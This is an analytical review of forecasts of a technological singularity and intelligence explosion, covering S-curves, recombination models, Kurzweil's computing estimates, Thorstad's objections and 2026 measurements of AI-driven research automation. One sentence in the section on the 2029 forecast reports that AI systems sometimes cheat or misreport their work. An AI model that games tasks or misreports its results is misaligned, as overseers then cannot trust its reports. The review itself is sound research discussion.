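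### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis, whose counts of milestones also led him to expect a slowdown, objects to extending any exponential very far. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argues that natural growth depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much remains. This gives a logistic curve, which looks exponential only at first.

Modis then estimates how much growth is left. Once a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, it is 15% away from the matching exponential, a gap that he thinks most people would notice. The ceiling is then only about seven times the current level. For US oil production, Moore's law and world population, he estimates that growth began to affect society seriously at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, so growth from there could be at most about 14-fold. But this calculation requires knowing the ceiling, which is what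 the two sides disagree about. For Moore's law, Modis required the curve to level off by the late 2020s before fitting it.

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says his law already includes S-curves. He says it covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, so output, oil and population are irrelevant. He thinks the physical limits of computation leave room for further improvement by a factor of trillions.

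This is narrower than his 2001 claim that the law applies to "all of technology". Limiting the law to information technology protects it from most of Modis's examples, but it also means that the wheel and the steam engine no longer count as evidence for it.

Early data can't settle the dispute. Suppose an exponential curve and two logistic curves, with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000, all start at 1 with practically the same growth rate.

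| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |

After a hundredfold increase, an analyst could easily fit three different curves to the data: an exponential that never levels off, a curve that levels off at ten times the current value, and one that levels off at a hundred times. The curve with the higher ceiling is only 1% below the exponential at this point, and prices, populations and transistor counts rarely follow any smooth curve that closely.

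This makes Modis's ceilings as doubtful as Kurzweil's exponentials. Modis admits that the uncertainty can be large. His S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 flattens during this century. When he used figures going back to the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. (He also says that this curve had completed 23% of its growth, which would put the ceiling at only about 26 billion.)

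Several of his forecasts have failed. He wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use the internet. He thought Moore's law had room for at most another eightfold increase. He was writing about Intel's processors, but Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012, and each of the two dies in its 2024 Blackwell processor has 104 billion, nearly fifteen times as many. He also expected new versions of Windows to come out faster and faster after the unusually long five-year gap between Windows XP and its successor, but Windows 10 went six years without a successor.

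Modis allows for new S-curves. He expected internet use to pause for about a decade and then start growing again, and he thinks that a sequence of small S-curves forms a larger one with its own ceiling. In his model, the small curves get longer until the middle of the large one and then get shorter, so if products are replaced three times as often as they used to be, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil sees the same shortening of product lives as a sign of acceleration.

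Modis and Kurzweil can each explain almost any outcome. If growth passes a ceiling, Modis can say that a new S-curve has begun, and if growth slows, Kurzweil can say that the next method has not arrived yet. To test either view, a forecaster would have to predict the date and size of the next S-curve.

### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the S-curve idea to AI. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, one for each period of enthusiasm in the field, to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The curves' midpoints, when growth is fastest, fall in about 1957, 1993 and 2024. If the pattern holds, the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough.

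The sum of three logistics accounts for 99.96% of the variation in the total, against 94.5% for an exponential. This is good evidence against a single smooth exponential, but it doesn't show that the total has a ceiling. A log-periodic power law, which analysts use for financial bubbles, accounts for 99.95%, and in its usual form it speeds up towards a critical date instead of levelling off. It fits almost as well as the three logistics on two of the other three measures, and clearly worse only on average percentage error.

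The data also stop before the estimated midpoint of the current wave, and a wave's ceiling is hard to estimate that early. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them. The ceilings of these three curves add up to about 1,260 systems, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,740. A few systems may fall outside the three categories, but probably not enough to explain a gap of nearly 500.

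A count of notable systems is a poor measure of ability, because a system that can do most office work would add as much to the total as one that plays a board game well. Jin and colleagues found a similar midpoint in late 2024 for the number of AI papers, but that number measures how active researchers are.

Later results don't settle whether growth was fastest in 2024. Epoch AI's capability index has risen steadily since then, but that is consistent with a peak in growth that year, because a logistic curve is almost straight near its midpoint. On the curve Jin and colleagues fitted, growth would have slowed by only about 7% by now.

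### New things from old

Models of recombination offer a different reason to expect acceleration, one that doesn't depend on any particular technology. If inventions combine existing things, every new invention adds to the possible combinations. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls things one step away from existing the "adjacent possible". Bellina and colleagues use this idea to explain several kinds of historical growth.

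Three elements, *a*, *b* and *c*, can form seven combinations if we count each element on its own: *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ac*, *bc* and *abc*. In general, *M* elements can form 2<sup>*M*</sup> − 1. If a fixed share *A* of these succeeds in each step, then

*M*<sub>next</sub> = *M* + *A*(2<sup>*M*</sup> − 1)

Suppose there are 10 elements, and one combination in a thousand succeeds and becomes a new element. The number of elements then grows from 10 to 11, 13, 22 and about 3,900. After one more step, the number has more than a thousand digits.

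In the continuous version of the model, elements appear smoothly instead of in steps. With the same starting numbers, the number of elements reaches infinity after about 1.4 steps. This never happens in the step-by-step version, because each step adds a finite number of elements. Bellina and colleagues consider the step-by-step version closer to reality and conclude that a singularity date is practically unrelated to when growth will slow. The model does not include the causes of a slowdown, such as scarce resources.

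This answers people who treat the date as a forecast, but it is a weak argument for moderate growth. A thousand-digit number of inventions is as impossible as an infinite number, since the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The steps also have a fixed length. If inventors worked faster as technology improved, the steps would get shorter, and infinitely many might fit into a finite time.

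Different rules for combining elements give different curves. For world population, Bellina and colleagues count only pairs of people, so growth is proportional to the square of the population, and the population follows von Foerster's hyperbola. For milestones, they count combinations of every size but make larger ones less likely to succeed, so the rate of new milestones follows a hyperbola.

Patents are the most direct test of whether technology is growing explosively, and they don't show that it is. Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of the patent office's technology codes. If every combination counts equally, each new code doubles the number of possible patents. The number of codes has grown roughly linearly, so patents should grow exponentially, which fits the data since 1900.

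Combining existing inventions produces explosive growth only if the new combinations quickly become ingredients for others. In 2016, the biologist Ricard Solé and colleagues showed that growth can stay finite if old inventions gradually stop being useful as ingredients.

### Trends and laws

Even a mechanism that worked in the past may stop working. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that a trend, unlike a law of nature, is a fact about a particular time and place, and that it lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. He gave the example of population growth and warned that a trend could last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968.

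Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws of development that let us predict its course. Perone's 2017 blog post *The same old historicism, now on AI* accuses Kurzweil of historicism. Perone doesn't dispute Kurzweil's predictions, only that they are scientific. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as using an exponential trend to prove that the singularity is inevitable. The economic historian Graeme Snooks similarly argues that forecasts of a singularity extend a past pattern without an adequate theory of what drives it.

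Kurzweil can answer that he has a theory. Popper had no objection to trends that someone had explained, provided the explanation included the conditions they depend on. Kurzweil's account depends on at least three:

- Better tools have to speed up research in proportion. Falling research productivity suggests that in most fields they don't.
- Spending on computation has to keep growing exponentially. It has done so for a long time, but it can't outgrow the world economy forever.
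- A new method has to be ready whenever an old one runs out. In computing this has happened four times, but in passenger aircraft and nuclear power it has not happened so reliably.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge scientifically, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. This is a weaker objection to Kurzweil, who predicts the price of computation rather than the inventions that will lower it. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

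An unbroken trend is evidence that the trend will continue, even if no law guarantees it. Kurzweil points out in his reply to Modis that the price-performance of computing has improved for more than a century, through several complete changes of technology. Someone who expects the improvement to stop should be able to name a condition it depends on that is about to fail.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough measure of how strong this evidence is. If we start with no idea how likely a trend is to break in any given year, and it has lasted *n* years, the chance that it lasts another *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Computing has improved for about 125 years, so by this rule the trend has an 86% chance of lasting another 20 years and a 56% chance of lasting another hundred.

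These figures are probably too high, because forecasters chose computing as their example after it had already improved for a long time. The trend is also most likely to break when one method can no longer be improved and another has to replace it, which has happened only four times. If we count those four replacements instead of years, the next one has a five in six chance of succeeding, and the next four have a five in nine chance of all succeeding.

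Laplace's rule also applies only to a trend that has lasted. Computing has become cheaper at a high percentage rate for many decades, so a forecaster has good reason to expect that to continue for the next ten or twenty years. The doubling time of computing per dollar stopped shrinking sometime after 2000, so the rule does not support a forecast that it will keep shrinking.

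## From faster change to superintelligence

If computing keeps getting cheaper and technology as a whole advances faster, the result could be abundant energy, longer lives or better weapons. Anyone who expects superintelligence in particular needs a further argument that faster progress would lead to it.

Bostrom mentions a simple argument from faster change to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), although he doesn't rely on it. It is that the world economy doubling every few weeks, as in Hanson's possible fourth phase, is hard to imagine without minds much faster than human ones. But this makes superintelligence a condition for growth that fast rather than a consequence of past acceleration, so if nobody can build such minds, the economy won't grow that fast.

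### Kurzweil's price for a brain

Kurzweil links faster change to superintelligence through the price of computing. He assumes that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection does 200 calculations a second, for a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) calculations a second. In "The Singularity: A Talk With Ray Kurzweil", which the website Edge published in 2001, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. He expected human-level AI somewhat later, in 2029, because people also had to work out the software.

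He also estimated that the world's computers in 2001 had a millionth of the computing power of all human brains, taking ten billion people to have about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second in total. He expected the computers to catch up around 2030, which requires their combined speed to double about every year and a half.

This second forecast may be only a few years early. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at the low precision that AI programs use, so matching 10<sup>26</sup> would take a hundred billion of them. A rough guess from chip sales is that the world has the equivalent of 30 million today. Epoch AI estimates that the total has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, it will reach a hundred billion in about 2033. But at the H100's 700 watts each, those chips would need about twenty times as much electricity as the world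 now generates, so chips would have to become far more efficient first.

The date of 2045 comes from extending the same price trend. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second by then, so that $1 trillion would buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains. No formula becomes infinite in 2045, and he could equally have chosen the year when the ratio reached a million. Computing power has also become cheaper more slowly than he expected. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling about every year and a half, as it has on average since 2000, $1,000 will not buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second until around 2080.

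The estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is uncertain too. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith considered figures from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations per second plausible. If computing power doubles every year and a half, it takes about twenty years to grow from the lowest of these figures to the highest.

### Computing power is not ability

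Even if we knew the correct price of the brain's computing power, we couldn't tell from it when a machine could do what a brain does. In a 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, used chess as an example. Players have Elo ratings, and someone rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Computers' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the programs both grew exponentially.

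If designing intelligent machines is like chess, self-improvement would produce little acceleration. In the post's formula, the yearly gain in intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so a machine that goes from 1,000 units of intelligence to a million only doubles its yearly gain.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) cites similar results for Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

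However, the chess result depends on the unit. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, which is exponential growth. We can avoid choosing a unit for intelligence by asking whether each generation of AI helps people build the next one in less time than the last one took, since time already has a unit.

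Kurzweil answered the objection about software by arguing that brain scanning would improve exponentially too. He expected that within thirty years engineers would have a complete map of the human brain and could copy its methods. Nobody has such a map yet, and AI companies instead trained large networks on text, images and code.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At the rate Kurzweil measured, falling prices explain growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. Most of the rest came from companies spending more.

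The 2029 forecast nevertheless looks much more plausible now than it did in 2001. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. The systems still sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

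If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will support Kurzweil's belief that computing power was the main obstacle. It will support his method less strongly, because $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of the computing he expected and the software didn't come from a map of the brain.

### Vinge's three mechanisms

Vinge's 1993 argument depends less than Kurzweil's on any one curve. In it, faster technological progress provides the hardware, machines improve themselves until they are superintelligent, and competition gives people a reason to build them. Of these, only self-improvement leads specifically to superintelligence. Competition explains why people would spend so much on AI rather than on something else, which Kurzweil's account leaves unexplained.

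The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster. Fisher and Severini propose adding a "competition explosion". Plenty of evidence supports this mechanism. For example, Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

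But competition doesn't remove every obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Kurzweil compared such resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. In the 2001 talk, he said that ethical debates had not held up any biological technology for even a week. A few months later, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells. Japanese researchers did get around the problem by reprogramming ordinary mouse cells, much as Kurzweil had predicted in the same talk, but not until 2006, five years after the restriction.

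### Bostrom's case without the curve

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously doesn't need to rely on extrapolating from past growth. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence, so physical processes can create it, and engineers may be able to do so faster. He also noted that transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and that if one route to superintelligence fails, another might work, such as simulating a brain in detail.

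He used surveys of AI researchers to estimate dates and concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini object that many of the researchers had probably absorbed Kurzweil's and Vinge's ideas, so the surveys may have reintroduced the argument from acceleration. Only 31% of the people invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

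We can test part of this objection by comparing the groups in the survey. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2048 in one conference group and 2040 in the other. It was 2050 both for members of a Greek AI association and for a group of the most-cited AI researchers. The choice of respondents may therefore have moved the date by about ten years, which isn't enough to change Bostrom's conclusion.

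All the groups could still have believed that technology was accelerating. The survey collected dates but not reasons, so it can't show whether they did, and Fisher and Severini say only that the influence is likely.

Their objection applies better to Bostrom's model of how fast AI would improve once it reached human level. The rate of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes, citing Moore's law and better software, that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If so, the same effort has produced ever larger gains, and recalcitrance must have fallen as capacity rose.

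If machines then supply the effort themselves, and more capable machines supply more of it, growth becomes hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

Thorstad points out that the research effort behind Moore's law grew many times over rather than staying constant, so recalcitrance was rising. Bostrom's claim that superintelligence is possible does not depend on historical trends, but this example of a very fast takeoff relies on a misreading of one. That trend, however, covers fifty years of computing, not the long acceleration of history.

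### Researchers that companies can copy

In the past, more people had more ideas, which improved technology, which in turn fed more people. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company with a model that can do research can run as many copies of the model as its computers allow.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run about 20 million AI researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that models used in one test on research tasks of up to eight hours. It assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

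This workforce can keep growing in two ways. In the software loop, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more or better AI researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises output or company revenue, which pays for more computers.

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on the idea production function, in which progress is proportional to *L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ</sup>. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *L* the research workforce. If AI does all the research and the workforce grows in proportion to *A*, then

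d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>λ+φ</sup>

where *c* is a constant. Growth is exponential if λ + φ is exactly 1. Above 1 it is faster than exponential, and below 1 the percentage rate falls. The same condition is often written as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/(1 − φ).

Fisher and Severini describe the same three possibilities in words. In stagnation, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations can clear them. In a steady state, innovations clear bottlenecks as fast as new ones appear, and in a singularity, they clear them faster. Their scheme includes no way to compare a bottleneck with an innovation, while λ and φ are at least in principle measurable.

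The table shows what different values of *r* would mean if φ is 0 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency.

| *r* | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 24 months | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 2.1 years |
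| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 15 days | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 4.5 months | 22 hours | 10 months |

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average of their estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

But the estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% ranges for two of the three areas include values well below 1. The average also has λ at 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. This is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues suggest that such a high estimate likely arises because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing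 power. If λ were 0.7 and φ close to 0, progress would slow even with every researcher automated.

Limits on computing power and training time could also slow the loop. If experiments need more computing power as models grow, a larger workforce would have to wait for more chips. Training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how such delays between rounds of research affect growth.

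### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives five arguments against the claim that self-improving AI will go through a long period of accelerating growth and end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that growth eventually meets physical limits, and that growth in computing power doesn't produce equal gains in ability.

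Even if good ideas get harder to find, a feedback loop can still accelerate if research effort grows fast enough, so this objection, the best known, is weaker than it looks.

Chips are his main example of falling productivity. But chip density doubled about five times as often as the number of researchers did, which puts *r* at around 5. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, progress would have sped up dramatically. For the US economy as a whole, each doubling of total factor productivity takes about three doublings of research effort, so *r* is about a third. The history of research therefore allows either outcome, depending on whether AI software behaves more like chips or more like the economy. (The figure for chips is probably too high for this purpose, because it counts spending on equipment as well as researchers.)

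His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Engineers may speed up the last tenth too, but any step that stays slow could hold up the rest.

Physical limits exist, but they don't rule out human-level intelligence in a small, efficient device, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. It is unclear how far above that level the limits lie.

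Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's claim that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would not have. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the early days of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer.

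When Thorstad wrote this, he could fairly say that nobody had offered a convincing measure of machine intelligence that grew exponentially. METR's time horizons are now such a measure, at least for software tasks, though the data cover only a few years.

Nobody has yet provided the evidence of *sustained* growth that he asks for. But a superintelligence doesn't need to be thousands of times more intelligent than people, so a much shorter period of fast growth, or a long period of steady growth, might be enough to produce one.

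### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with existing data. They ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, which they put at about 1
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capabilities index, which is largely unknown
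- the number of index points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each new index point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, for example, are one point apart, with Opus 4.8 scoring higher.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and did not clearly help engineers when it came out in February 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

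The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With research effort tripling every year, the higher figure would reduce the required gain to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But they think the fourfold gain behind the 9% is probably an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% a point. An average over more than a year could also hide a recent increase.

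Anthropic has published another measure of automation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. These figures warrant some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic also reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is consistent with the 26% figure, because if Claude did that share of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Fully automating some tasks would double the pace only if they made up half the work. The real speed-up could be larger than 1.35 times, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead.

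Other evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming useful for more than writing code. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next research step with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold. They think newer systems are probably approaching it, and want governments to prepare before it is clear whether an intelligence explosion will happen. A low but realistic chance of one would justify preparing. Their paper therefore gives more support for taking the possibility seriously than for any particular date.

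Even a loop that passed the threshold might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most other work needs. AI can practise coding and mathematics quickly because a computer can check the answers, but results in biology or management may take months or years. So AI could become far better than people at improving scores on AI benchmarks while remaining ordinary at much else. It would then fall short of superintelligence, which has to exceed people in almost every field.

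The acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's share to zero, training will still need half as much computing power as before.

### Nordhaus looks for signs in the economy

The economic loop can add to the software loop, so the two together might pass a threshold that neither passes alone. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), Nordhaus tested whether the wider economy was heading for explosive growth.

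His central question is how easily information technology can replace everything else. If computers can easily replace workers, production shifts to computers as their prices fall, and growth speeds up. If they can't, the parts of the economy that improve slowly take up most spending and hold growth back.

Nordhaus looked for changes that should appear as an economy approaches a singularity, such as faster productivity growth. He found no such change in five of his seven tests. In the other two, he found that capital was earning a growing share of income compared with labour, and that information technology made up a growing share of capital. He extended these two trends and estimated that they would take roughly a century to reach the levels at which growth would explode.

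His data predate the recent boom in AI investment, which has probably raised the share of information technology faster than he projected. But productivity growth has only returned to its 1990s pace. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

These tests would probably detect a software explosion late. It would begin inside a few AI companies, and national statistics might not show it until those companies had sold the results to everyone else.

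### A fast forecast and a slow one

In May 2026, Jack Clark made one of the fastest forecasts, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is faster still, judging by its title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

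A pilot survey that METR published in August 2025 points to slower change. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. The survey is more than a year old, and its question differed from Clark's. An AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, so the forecasts disagree less than they seem to.

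Neither the fast forecasts nor the slow one depends on a centuries-long trend. Chan and colleagues note that if METR's trend since 2024 continues, AI would be completing AI research projects of several months by mid-2028. That forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches about nine months of full-time work by June 2028. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the rate in METR's data since 2019, it reaches only a little over one month. The forecasts differ because one extends the trend since 2019 and the other the trend since 2024.

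Sceptics rely more on longer history. One of their best reasons to expect AI progress to slow is the fall in research productivity since the 1930s, which comes from the same economic record that some forecasters use as evidence of acceleration. Even Chan and colleagues use this record mainly to choose the form of their equations. They take their numbers for AI from recent AI research, and don't use the milestones, the ancient population figures or the growth of world output in the calculation.
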